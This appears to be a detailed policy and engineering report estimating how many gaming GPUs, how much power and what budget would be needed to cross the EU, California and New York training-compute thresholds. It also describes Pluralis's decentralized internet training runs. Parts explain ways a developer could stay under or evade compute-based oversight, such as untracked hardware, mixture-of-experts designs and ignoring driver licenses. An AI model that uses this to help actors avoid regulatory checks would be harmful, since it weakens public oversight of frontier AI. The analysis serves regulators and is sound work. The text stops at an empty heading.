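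A longer run with fewer cards draws less power but uses the same total electricity. Spread over a year, the job takes 4,800 cards and about 2.9 MW, and still uses 25 GWh. A faster or more efficient chip does reduce the total. With the same allowances, an RTX 5090 needs about 0.75 kilowatts, and 5,800 of them at the measured FP8 rate would use about 10 GWh. An H100 in a standard eight-chip server needs about 1.4 kilowatts with cooling, and 2,900 of them would also use about 10 GWh.

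Industrial electricity prices vary by country and size of customer. Industrial customers in much of Europe pay 10 to 20 US cents per kilowatt-hour, while many American factories pay slightly less than 10. At the European prices, electricity would cost between $2.5 million and $5 million for the RTX 4090 run, and between $1 million and $2 million for the other two.

A regulator can also compare a provider's compute figure with its electricity use. According to the Commission's FAQ, providers must document both computational resources and energy consumption and supply this information to the AI Office on request. At the cautious rate, an RTX 4090 performs about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per kilowatt-hour, including overheads, so 10^24 FLOP on such cards would use about 2.5 GWh. A provider that reported 10^24 FLOP but 25 GWh of electricity would need to explain the tenfold difference.

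### Buying the cards or paying by the hour

The RTX 4090 launched at $1,599 and the RTX 5090 at $1,999. At those prices, 17,500 RTX 4090s would cost $28 million and 5,800 RTX 5090s about $12 million, excluding servers. Launch prices are unlikely to be available in late 2026. NVIDIA has moved its production to the newer generation, so a buyer of RTX 4090s would depend on old stock and used cards, and the RTX 5090 is scarce. Every extra $1,000 per card adds $17.5 million to the RTX 4090 order and $5.8 million to the RTX 5090 order. If RTX 5090s cost twice their launch price, the cards alone would cost about $23 million.

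The hourly price the Tsinghua team calculated for Puro-2B gives a rough ceiling on the cost of building the cluster. At $0.31 an hour, one card costs about $13,600 over five years of continuous use. Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would account for about $3,300 of that, leaving about $10,300 for the card and its share of the server. On those assumptions, a cluster of 5,800 cards would cost up to $60 million to build, before storage and networking.

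Counting only the hours used cuts the cost of the same run from $60 million to $4.3 million. At the measured FP8 rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 14 million card-hours, at $0.31 each. The difference arises because the run lasts 100 days, only about a twentieth of the cards' five-year life. The hourly price is based on other work paying for the rest of that life, so a developer who built a cluster for a single run would have to resell the cards to get close to $4.3 million.

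| | RTX 4090, cautious rate | RTX 5090, measured FP8 rate | H100, BF16 at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for 100 days | 17,500 | 5,800 | 2,900 |
| Power | 10.5 MW | 4.4 MW | 4.1 MW |
| Electricity | 25 GWh | 10 GWh | 10 GWh |
| Chips alone | $28 million (launch price) | $12 million (launch price) | $70–90 million |
| Chip-hours | 42 million | 14 million | 7 million |
| Cost by the hour | $13 million at $0.31 | $4.3 million at $0.31 | $28 million at $4.00 |

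The H100 purchase cost is based on $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, a typical price in recent years. The $4.00 is the Tsinghua team's price for renting an H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. Applying $0.31 to the RTX 4090 probably overstates its cost, because that price is for the newer card.

Much of the gaming cards' more than sixfold cost advantage in the last row comes from comparing FP8 training on those cards with BF16 training on H100s. If the H100s also trained in FP8, at the same share of their peak as Puro-2B's cards, the job would take 2.9 million GPU-hours and cost about $11.5 million. The remaining factor of 2.7 is the difference in price per operation that led the Tsinghua team to use gaming cards.

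In its 2024 questions and answers, the Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Building a gaming cluster costs an amount in the same range, so hobbyists couldn't afford a 10^25 run even with gaming cards. An organization that already owned several thousand cards could do one for a few million dollars in running costs, if the measured FP8 rate held for a much larger model.

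### NVIDIA's license

NVIDIA's license terms are another obstacle to such a cluster. Since late 2017, the license for its GeForce driver, the software that makes the gaming cards work, has excluded use in data centers, except for blockchain processing. NVIDIA said at the time that it didn't intend to stop research below data-center scale. The boundary is vague, but a building with 17,500 cards is clearly a data center.

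The restriction leaves so few gaming cards for rent that a developer can't simply order 5,800 of them at $0.31 an hour. A company that hopes to sell its model in Europe would also have to describe its computing resources in its technical documentation, which would create a written record of its breach.

NVIDIA's driver license is a weak safeguard for a compute threshold. It is a private contract that NVIDIA can waive, change or choose not to enforce, and it exists to protect the market for more expensive chips. A developer willing to ignore the AI Act would probably ignore the license too.

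### Fitting the model into memory

The cards also have to hold the model in memory. Under the common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, training compute is 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters), or 120 × parameters². A run at the 10^25 threshold would therefore train a model with about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens.

At 16 bytes per parameter, such a model needs about 4.6 terabytes of memory. That would fill about 190 RTX 4090s, leaving no room for activations. With the 32 gigabytes of an RTX 5090, the number falls to about 145.

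The 17,500 cards have 420 terabytes of memory between them, enough for about 90 copies of the model, so total memory isn't the problem. Developers also don't have to store everything 90 times. Of the 16 bytes per parameter, about 12 hold the running averages and a high-precision version of the parameter, which the computer needs only when it adjusts the parameters. If developers split this data across the copies instead of repeating it in each one, each copy fits on about 50 cards. Offloading data from the cards lowers the number further.

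The network would also be fast enough. With batches of 16 million tokens, the size Meta reached with Llama 3.1 405B, a 100-day run has about 24 seconds for each batch. If 190 cards share a copy of the model, each card holds about 1.5 billion parameters and must combine 3 gigabytes of corrections with the other copies every 24 seconds. For a server with eight cards, that averages about 16 gigabits per second, or 4% of the 400 that Puro-2B's servers had.

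### Keeping thousands of cards busy

It is harder to keep every card busy. A pipeline needs a steady supply of text, but a batch of 16 million tokens contains only about 3,900 texts of 4,096 tokens, the length used for Puro-2B. With 17,500 cards, there are more than four for every text.

For a simple pipeline with S stages that processes a batch in M pieces, the idle share is (S − 1) ÷ (M + S − 1). Suppose that a cluster has C cards and the whole batch has P pieces. If each stage is one card, there are C ÷ S copies of the model, and each gets M = P × S ÷ C pieces. Putting this into the formula, and ignoring the small difference between S and S − 1, gives

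idle share ≈ C ÷ (C + P).

Only the total number of cards and the number of pieces matter. The number of cards per copy cancels out: with fewer cards per copy, each pipeline is shorter, but the same batch is split among more copies.

For 17,500 cards and 3,900 pieces, the idle share is 82%. Adding cards barely helps, because the cluster can never do more work than 3,900 fully busy cards. At the 102 teraFLOPS per card that Sun and colleagues measured with their largest model, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take at least about 290 days, however many RTX 4090s were arranged this way.

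Slicing the texts, as MEPipe does, raises the limit. Slices of 512 tokens would turn the same batch into about 31,000 pieces:

| Cards | Idle share, whole texts | Idle share, slices of 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 17,500 | 82% | 36% |
| 5,800 | 60% | 16% |
| 4,800 | 55% | 13% |
| 1,600 | 29% | 5% |

These figures are idealized. Very short slices make the arithmetic less efficient, while better schedules can fill some of the gaps. A developer could also use bigger batches, though the model would then learn somewhat less from each token. Even with these adjustments, a large cluster wastes a larger share of its time than a small one, so halving the length of a run takes more than twice as many cards.

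Data-center clusters get around the shortage of pieces with tensor parallelism. Eight H100s split every layer and act as one large chip, so there are one-eighth as many pipeline stages to keep supplied with text. But the chips must combine their partial results about four times per layer for every token. For a 290-billion-parameter model with a width of 16,384, that comes to about 131 kilobytes per token per layer.

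Without fast direct links, gaming cards exchange data slowly. In *Testing the 4090 48GB*, main-horse measured an average of 9.9 gigabytes per second when seven modified RTX 4090s combined a large block of data using NVIDIA's standard driver. At that speed, sending 131 kilobytes takes about 13 microseconds, while the arithmetic takes 24 microseconds if eight cards share it at 102 teraFLOPS each. Unless the software can do both at once, the cards would spend roughly 36% of their time exchanging data.

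Losing 36% of 102 teraFLOPS to idle time leaves 65, almost the same as the cautious rate of 66 in the main table. Using tensor parallelism with whole texts adds the loss from exchanging data to the same 36% idle time, which leaves about 42 teraFLOPS, or 25% utilization. The cautious rate is therefore a fair guess for 17,500 cards with very good software, and the 20% row is closer to what a less capable team might get.

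Idle time has less effect at the measured FP8 rate because that rate requires fewer cards. With short slices, idle time raises the count from 5,800 to about 7,100 cards for a 100-day run, and from 1,600 to about 1,700 for a year-long run.

### Smaller models, more data

A developer can reach the same training compute with a smaller model and more text. A model with 70 billion parameters passes 10^25 FLOP after training on about 24 trillion tokens. Each copy needs 1.1 terabytes of memory, or 47 RTX 4090s instead of 190. With 30 billion parameters and 56 trillion tokens, 20 cards can hold a copy.

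Training a smaller model on more text is an easy way around the memory problem, and many developers already do something close to this because a smaller model is cheaper to run once trained. However, the scaling experiments behind the 20-token yardstick imply that a 70-billion-parameter model trained with 10^25 FLOP ends up only about as good as a well-proportioned model trained with half as much compute. The developer also has to find four times as much text as a well-proportioned model would need at 10^25 FLOP, or repeat some of it.

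With a smaller model, there would still be too few pieces of work to go around. Even if the whole model fitted on one card, each card would need its own text to work on, so a batch of 3,900 texts would leave most of the 17,500 cards idle.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of the largest recent models are mixtures of experts, which make the memory problem worse. The cards have to store all of the parameters, not just the active ones that count toward training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. At 16 bytes each, all 671 billion would fill about 450 RTX 4090s, more than twice as many as the 290-billion-parameter model needs. The experts also sit on different cards, and gaming cards are slow to send tokens to each other.

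A mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic needed for training. DeepSeek-V3's training on 14.8 trillion tokens comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the six-operations rule, a third of the EU's threshold. A group limited by its number of cards could use this design to get a better model without reaching 10^25. This raises the question of where the regulator should set the threshold, since the same model trained on H100s would also fall outside the presumption.

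### Cards with 48 gigabytes

Some RTX 4090s have been modified to have 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the standard amount. NVIDIA never sold this version, but main-horse had temporary access to a server with seven of them and found that they worked with the standard driver. In a matrix test, one card reached 170.3 teraFLOPS, 3% above the official peak for the ordinary card. It also ran a 13-billion-parameter language model that needed 26.7 gigabytes, more than a standard RTX 4090 can hold. It ran the model slightly faster than NVIDIA's RTX 6000 Ada, a professional card with the same amount of memory.

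These short tests on a single server give little evidence of how such cards would hold up over months of training. If the cards are reliable, the 290-billion-parameter model would need about 96 of them per copy instead of 190. The extra memory could also hold activations, which would reduce recomputation.

The cards with doubled memory still wouldn't have enough work to stay busy in a large cluster, because the idle share doesn't depend on how many of them hold one copy of the model. Unlike the ordinary RTX 4090, they also can't use the modified driver for direct transfers between cards, which is one of the main remedies for the card's slow connections. According to a correction by main-horse, who had first assumed the driver would work, the cause is a limit on how much of the card's memory the rest of the computer can address.

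## The 10^26 threshold in California and New York

California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final version, which has the same thresholds as California's law, in March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

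Both laws regulate "frontier models". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian text, defines one as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". That total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks.

Neither definition mentions hardware or number formats. An FP8 operation counts as much as a BF16 operation, and 8-bit integer operations count too, so a developer can't lower the total by switching formats.

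### Small and large developers

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Because the definition includes compute the developer intends to use, it applies from the first day of a run planned to pass 10^26. A developer whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

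| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Every frontier developer | publishes a short report with each new frontier model; reports serious safety incidents | the same |
| Large developers only | publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; summarize their risk assessments | the same, and register with the state |
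| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Location | no explicit limit | models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Universities | no exemption | exempt for academic research |

In both states, the deadline shrinks to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

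California's fines apply only to large developers, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, and the law firm Davis Polk reads New York's the same way. A startup that passed 10^26 on gaming cards would therefore have to publish a short report and report any incidents to the state, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a "person" can be an individual, a company or a "group of persons acting in concert". Volunteers who trained a model together on their own gaming cards could therefore count as a developer even if they had never formed a company.

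In the law's findings, California's legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model meets the definitions, and untracked hardware makes that verification harder.

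Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that in July 2026 Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed a law similar to California's and New York's. The law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, and adds yearly independent audits for large developers.

### From Executive Order 14110 to the bills in Congress

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies using more than 10^26 operations to train a model. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, before either state passed its law.

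The order also set a hardware threshold, which covered any cluster in a single data center with fast internal links and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. It didn't specify a number format, and a gaming card's peak speed depends heavily on the format. A cluster of 175,000 RTX 4090s has a peak of 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second in BF16, well below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^20 in FP8 with 16-bit accumulation, slightly above it.

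Congress doesn't appear to have passed any law that changes the figure. The main House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would keep it, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A new Commerce Department official would review the threshold at least every two years, but could only raise it. If better algorithms made dangerous models possible with less compute, lowering the threshold would take another act of Congress. The European Commission, by contrast, can raise or lower the EU's threshold.

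The bill also classifies developers differently. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The cost method used for 10^25 puts a cluster of RTX 5090s big enough for 10^26 at up to about $600 million before storage and networking. A developer with no other large project could build the cluster and train the model while having only the bill's lightest duties.

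The bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. The summary lists the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. As of September 2026, the bill had not left committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Senators were negotiating a separate bill that month. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

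### 175,000 cards for 100 days

Every count for 10^25 grows tenfold:

- At the cautious rate, 10^26 ÷ (5.7 × 10^20 FLOP per card) ≈ 175,000 RTX 4090s. At 0.6 kilowatts each, they draw about 105 MW and use 250 GWh in 100 days.
- At the measured FP8 rate, the run takes about 58,000 RTX 5090s, or 56,000 at Puro-2B's unrounded speed. They draw about 43 MW and use 100 GWh.
- H100s at 40% utilization in BF16 would number about 29,000 and draw about 41 MW.

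A site drawing 10 MW might pass for an ordinary industrial customer, but one drawing 100 MW needs its own substation and usually years of planning with the grid operator. The electricity supply would therefore reveal a single-site cluster of this size even if nobody tracked the GPUs.

### Card sales and the memory shortage

NVIDIA doesn't publish sales by model, so any comparison with the market is rough. Jon Peddie Research counted about 9 to 12 million desktop graphics cards shipped per quarter in 2025, nearly all with NVIDIA chips. Most were mid-range cards. If 2% to 5% were top models, a quarter with 10 million shipments would include 200,000 to 500,000 of them. A buyer of 58,000 RTX 5090s would then take 12% to 29% of that quarter's top cards.

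Such an order would be much harder to fill in 2026. AI data centers are buying so much memory that too little is left for other products, and gaming cards compete for the same factories. Each RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, as much as four 8-gigabyte cards, so a manufacturer short of memory has good reason to make the cheaper cards instead. Making 58,000 RTX 5090s would take about 930,000 two-gigabyte memory chips.

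The shortage limits new purchases, but many people already own these cards. In surveys of users of Steam, the largest store for PC games, around 1% have had an RTX 4090. Steam has more than 130 million monthly users, which suggests that gamers alone are using roughly a million of the cards. The survey is voluntary and the estimate could easily be off by half, but 175,000 would still be a modest share of the cards that exist. Bringing that many together, physically or over a network, is harder than finding them.

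### How long a run can usefully last

A developer with fewer cards can still reach the threshold by training for longer, because the laws count total operations and set no time limit. For example, 13,000 RTX 4090s would reach 10^26 operations in about 3.7 years. But hardware and algorithms improve during the run, so past a certain length the developer would do better to start later.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, work out where that point lies. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget, wants to finish by date T and must choose a starting date S. The compute that a dollar buys grows at a rate g per year, so a later start gets better chips but leaves less time to use them:

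compute = H × e^(g × S) × (T − S)

Here H is the compute per dollar per year at the outset. The slope of this expression as S changes is

H × e^(g × S) × [g × (T − S) − 1],

which is zero when T − S = 1 ÷ g. With more time than that before the deadline, waiting a day gains more than it loses. With less, the developer should already have started.

Better algorithms and growing budgets also reward waiting. They multiply the result in the same way, so their growth rates add up:

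longest useful run = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + software growth + investment growth)

The rates are continuous, meaning each is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. If the compute that algorithms need for the same result falls to a third each year, the software growth rate is ln 3, or about 1.10.

With the figures available in 2022, Sevilla and colleagues got 1 ÷ (0.28 + 0.54 + 1.03) = 0.54 years, or 6.5 months. Growth has been faster since. Epoch AI, the research group that published the analysis, now estimates that software improves by a factor of 3 per year and hardware by a factor of 1.35. It also estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. That growth reflects both better hardware and rising investment, so the factor of 5 can replace the separate hardware and investment figures in the formula.

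| Assumptions | Sum of rates | Longest useful run |
|---|---|---|
| Compute × 5 and software × 3 per year | 2.71 | 4.4 months |
| The same, leaving out the growth in run length | 2.37 | 5.1 months |
| Hardware × 1.35 and software × 3, flat budget | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| Hardware × 1.35 only | 0.30 | 3.3 years |

The second row corrects for longer training runs, which account for part of the fivefold growth. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 per year. At recent growth rates, the limit is between four and five months. It is inversely proportional to the rates, so halving them all would double it to between nine and ten months.

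Investment is the weakest part of this estimate. A growing budget is a reason to delay only if the developer can't add chips during a run, and Epoch AI thinks developers can do this with some engineering work. Epoch therefore prefers the 8.6-month figure, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Sevilla and colleagues added a similar case to their analysis in May 2026. With the 2022 growth rates, the limit is 10.2 months for a developer who keeps adding new chips.

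Gaming cards' performance per dollar also improves more slowly than the formula assumes. At launch prices, the RTX 4090 cost $9.70 per teraFLOPS of BF16 and the RTX 5090 cost $9.50, an improvement of about 2% in more than two years. The 2026 shortage has probably erased that gain. Someone who already owns a fixed pool of cards has little reason to wait except for better algorithms, so the limit becomes 1 ÷ 1.10 years, or about 11 months.

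The formula describes developers competing to have the best model by some date. A group that isn't competing could train for three years, and its model would still fall under the laws. But with algorithms improving threefold each year, a developer starting at the end of that period could match the result with a twenty-seventh of the compute. A regulator can reasonably treat a year as the longest run worth planning for, which also sets the smallest cluster worth worrying about:

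| Length of run | RTX 4090s, cautious rate | Power | RTX 5090s, measured FP8 rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 585,000 | 350 MW | 193,000 | 145 MW |
| 100 days | 175,000 | 105 MW | 58,000 | 43 MW |
| 4.4 months | 131,000 | 79 MW | 43,000 | 32 MW |
| 8.6 months | 67,000 | 40 MW | 22,000 | 17 MW |
| One year | 48,000 | 29 MW | 16,000 | 12 MW |

### Eighteen trillion tokens

A run this size also needs a lot of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^26 FLOP trains a model of about 910 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. That is about 13 times as much text as Puro-2B used, but it isn't out of reach. FineWeb, a free collection of filtered web text, held about 15 trillion tokens when Hugging Face released it in 2024. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on more than 30 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*

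Data becomes a problem if the developer chooses a smaller model to save memory. At 10^26, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 240 trillion tokens, far more than any developer is known to have used, so most of them would have to be repeated or machine-generated. Even a 300-billion-parameter model needs 56 trillion. The limited supply of good text therefore favors a very large model for a 10^26 run. By the earlier memory calculation, a single copy of the 910-billion-parameter model would fill about 610 RTX 4090s.

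One advantage of more data is that it allows bigger batches, which keep more cards busy. Epoch AI, drawing on experiments by Bergsma and colleagues, assumes that the largest useful batch grows with the square root of the number of training tokens, reaching 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion. For a run on 18 trillion tokens, that gives a batch of about 104 million. This may be too high, since DeepSeek-V3's batches reached only 63 million tokens in a run on 14.8 trillion.

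A batch of 104 million tokens, cut into slices of 512, makes about 204,000 pieces of work. For 175,000 cards, the idle-time formula, cards ÷ (cards + pieces), then gives an idle share of 46%, which is more than the cautious rate allows for. If the estimate instead starts from the 102 teraFLOPS that Sun and colleagues measured with their largest model and subtracts the idle time, a 100-day run would take about 256,000 RTX 4090s and a year-long run 37,000.

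Finishing in 100 days instead of a year takes seven times as many cards, although a year is less than four times as long. At the measured FP8 rate, the same adjustment gives 81,000 RTX 5090s for 100 days and 17,000 for a year. These figures assume good software and no breakdowns, but they suggest that anyone using gaming cards to reach 10^26 would prefer a run close to a year long.

### The largest known training runs

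xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Repeating it in 100 days would take about 880,000 RTX 4090s at the cautious rate, or 290,000 RTX 5090s at the measured FP8 rate. The RTX 4090s would draw more than 500 MW, and their number is close to the rough estimate of how many RTX 4090s gamers own.

Grok 4's training run is probably no longer the largest, but developers have published little about the compute used to train newer models. If training compute kept growing fivefold each year, the largest run of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, equivalent to 4.4 million RTX 4090s running for 100 days. Epoch AI has also outlined a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP on a 10-gigawatt network of data centers, the scale it projects for the end of the decade. That would take 88 million RTX 4090s running for 100 days,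 about as many cards as the total number of desktop graphics cards sold worldwide in two years.

Gaming cards are falling behind the largest runs, but the compute needed to match a given model is also falling. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a developer in December 2026 could match Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of its compute, which is almost exactly 10^26. Epoch AI's range for the yearly improvement, twofold to sixfold, puts the figure between 4 × 10^25 and 1.9 × 10^26. A small group might need more compute because it may not know the leading companies' best methods. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 would match Grok 4 and fall outside both state laws.

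## Pluralis Node-0: a training run on 1,700 consumer GPUs over the internet

In September 2025, Pluralis, a company that trains models on hardware belonging to many different people, used more than 1,700 consumer GPUs around the world to train a language model with 7.5 billion parameters. The GPUs in this run, called Node-0, were connected only by the internet, whereas Puro-2B's shared a building and a fast network. Pluralis was a small company that had raised $7.6 million by March of that year, according to Weiss (2025), *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*.

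*Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, by Snewin, gives the fullest account of the run. The run lasted more than three weeks and had 303 active participants, some with connections as slow as 80 megabits per second (Mbps). Under the joining instructions, Pluralis' *node0*, participants needed an NVIDIA card with at least 16 gigabytes of memory and could use rented cloud machines as well as home computers.

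The model processed 36.6 billion tokens, according to the list of past runs in Pluralis' *What is Agora?*. The training compute was therefore about

6 × (7.5 × 10^9) × (3.66 × 10^10) ≈ 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

Node-0's total compute was a tenth of what Luo and colleagues used for Puro-2B, which they trained on at most 96 cards. A single RTX 4090 at the cautious rate would match Node-0's total in about nine months.

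Snewin doesn't give the number of cards online at once or the run's throughput, but the token count puts an upper limit on the throughput. Processing 36.6 billion tokens over 21 days takes about 20,000 tokens per second, or 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole network. Fourteen RTX 4090s in one room would match that at the cautious rate.

Dividing that speed by 1,700 gives a per-card speed below 1% of the cautious rate. This is almost certainly too low, because the 1,700 probably includes every card that joined, even briefly. Only 78 participants contributed more than 10^18 FLOP each, an amount an RTX 4090 can compute in about four hours. Node-0 shows that the method works, but a usable per-card speed has to come from its successor, Pluralis-8B.

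Pluralis judged the model's quality by its training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The final loss was 2.75, meaning the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. The loss stayed close to that of a comparison run on centralized hardware. The result was still weak because the run used few tokens for a model of that size. It used 36.6 billion, or about five per parameter, which is a quarter of the usual yardstick. Snewin writes that decentralized training still has a long way to go before it can compete with centralized training.

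### How a text passes through the model

Most other large internet runs, including Covenant-72B, use data parallelism, so every participant needs enough hardware for a full copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, Node-0's model takes 120 gigabytes, far more than any gaming card has. Pluralis instead used pipeline parallelism, with several cards holding copies of each group of layers, or stage. Training goes as follows:

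1. A coordinating program, which needs no GPU, sends a text to a card in the first stage.
2. That card computes its layers' activations and returns them to the coordinator, which forwards them to a card in the next stage.
3. A card in the last stage predicts each next token and calculates the error.
4. The coordinator takes the error signal back through the stages in reverse, and each card works out corrections, called gradients, for its own layers.
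5. Once the cards in a stage have together processed enough texts, they average their corrections and update their copies of the layers.

The second and fourth steps are the bottleneck. In Snewin's example, a text has 4,096 tokens and the model represents each token with 4,096 numbers of 4 bytes. One activation is then 67 megabytes, which takes about 5 seconds to send at 100 Mbps. An RTX 3090 needs only 0.04 to 0.07 seconds to do one layer's arithmetic on that text. If each layer were on a different card, sending the activations forward through all 32 layers would take about three minutes, and the cards would be idle for roughly 99% of that time.

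### Compression into a shared subspace

Pluralis got around this by changing the model so that its activations can be described with far fewer numbers. Each layer in a language model adds its output to a running list of numbers for every token. In an ordinary model, those additions can vary in 4,096 independent directions. Pluralis restricts them all to the same small set of directions, called a shared subspace. Fewer numbers are then enough to describe them, just as two coordinates are enough to locate any point on a tabletop in a three-dimensional room.

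Let x be the part of a token's list that the layers have built up, and let U be a table with 4,096 rows and k columns that defines the subspace. The sending card computes x × U, which has k numbers, and the receiving card multiplies the result by U transposed to recover x exactly. Both cards already have the fixed part of the token's list, so the sending card doesn't send it. For 100-fold compression of Node-0's activations, k is about 41.

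The activation then takes about 0.05 seconds to send at 100 Mbps, roughly as long as the RTX 3090 takes to process it. The card can work on one text while another is in transit, so most of the delay doesn't slow training.

Pluralis calls the compression lossless, which is true of the transfer, but the model itself is more restricted than an ordinary one. *Agora*, the technical report on Pluralis-8B (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), reports 8.6 billion trainable parameters, compared with about 12 billion for an unrestricted version. The centralized comparison run had the same restriction, so it tests the effect of training over the internet but not the effect of the subspace restriction. Snewin cites earlier experiments in which restricted and ordinary models of about 8 billion parameters performed similarly.

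The fifth step needs compression too. The corrections for one layer of Node-0's model take up about 800 megabytes, which would take 64 seconds to send at 100 Mbps. Pluralis approximated them with the product of two much smaller tables, which cut the data to 12.5 megabytes and the transfer to one second. Unlike the subspace method, this approximation loses information.

### Why wider models suffer less from slow links

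Node-0 built on SWARM, a method that Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023 for running a pipeline on unreliable machines. SWARM keeps several machines in every stage and routes each text as it goes, so a text can bypass a machine that has gone offline. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) reports that SWARM trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model over 200 Mbps connections at about half the normal speed. Long founded Pluralis, so he has an interest in the method's success.

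Wider models have the same advantage over the internet as in a cluster's pipeline, as the SWARM paper points out. A layer of width d has about 12 × d² parameters, so its forward pass takes about 24 × d² FLOP per token, while the activation it passes on has only d numbers. Dividing one by the other gives

arithmetic per number sent ≈ 24 × d.

Compression multiplies the ratio by another 100 if the compression rate stays the same. A 290-billion-parameter model with a width of 16,384 is four times as wide as Node-0's model, so a card running at the same speed would need a quarter of the bandwidth for its activations.

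The advantage doesn't extend to the download a card needs when it joins. On Node-0, this was 2.4 gigabytes for each layer the card would hold, or about three minutes at 100 Mbps. A layer four times as wide has sixteen times as many parameters, so its download would take more than 50 minutes. The larger model would also need about 90 layers. If each card could hold only one, every text would pass through about 90 stages, each adding network delay. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that extra stages cancel part of the gain from extra width.

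### Departing machines and drifting weights

The averaging step caused most of Node-0's trouble. Suppose three cards hold the same layers and each averages a third of the corrections. If one card leaves halfway through, its third stays unfinished, and the other two continue with different values for it. Ordinary training software would stop and restart from the last saved copy. Cards left so often that such software would have spent much of its time restarting.

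Pluralis let training continue even when an averaging round was incomplete. In some rounds, a card exchanged corrections with only a tenth of its peers. This caused weight drift, in which copies of the same layers gradually became different, so a text's result depended on which copies it passed through. To reduce these differences, the cards also averaged a small part of the parameters themselves after every fifth update. Pluralis removed any card that failed two averaging rounds in a row.

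New cards added to the drift, because a card that spends minutes downloading its layers starts with an outdated copy. Node-0 allowed downloads to begin only in the first tenth of a round and made a card start again if it fell more than five rounds behind.

Slow cards were easier to handle. NVIDIA's T4, an old data-center card, takes about five times as long as an RTX 3090 to process the same text, but the coordinators choose a card for every text, so they can send more work to the fast ones. SWARM's original rule put new cards at the front of the queue to measure their speed. At Node-0, this meant that faster cards waited while slow ones kept joining, taking work and leaving. Moving new cards to the back of the queue solved the problem.

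For Pluralis-8B, the company replaced most of this averaging. Each card updates its layers from its own work, and after every 20 updates the cards in a stage average 5% of their parameters in the background. Only Pluralis's own machines do the averaging, so none of the result is lost when a contributor leaves. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues found that training slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the cards completed the averaging rounds, and recovered once they removed the failing cards.

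A card that joins with old parameters must also spend 500 updates catching up before its work counts, which took about seven hours in the live run. With 669 arrivals, catching up could have taken nearly a tenth of the contributors' time.

### The 2026 runs

| | Node-0 | Pluralis-8B | Pluralis-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | May–June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Parameters | 7.5 billion | 8.6 billion | about 13 billion |
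| Tokens | 36.6 billion | 500 billion | 62.4 billion |
| Compute, by the six-operations rule | 1.6 × 10^21 | 2.6 × 10^22 | 4.9 × 10^21 |

Pluralis-8B used the most training compute of the three. Pluralis measured 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, including attention, so the run was well above the proposed treaty's 10^22 FLOP threshold by either count. The model reached a loss of 2.41 in 40 days.

The 13-billion-parameter run was mainly a test of a new design. In Pluralis's *Training Architecture*, cards send activations directly to the next stage instead of returning them to a coordinator, which removes one network transfer from each handoff. A central service on Pluralis's machines still tracks which participants are online.

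Pluralis-8B ran on about 100 cards at a time, 60 from contributors and 44 from Pluralis. Over the whole run, 330 contributor machines took turns in those 60 places. The total alone would make the run seem several times larger than it was, and Node-0's count of 1,700 cards probably overstates its size in the same way.

### Useful speed per card

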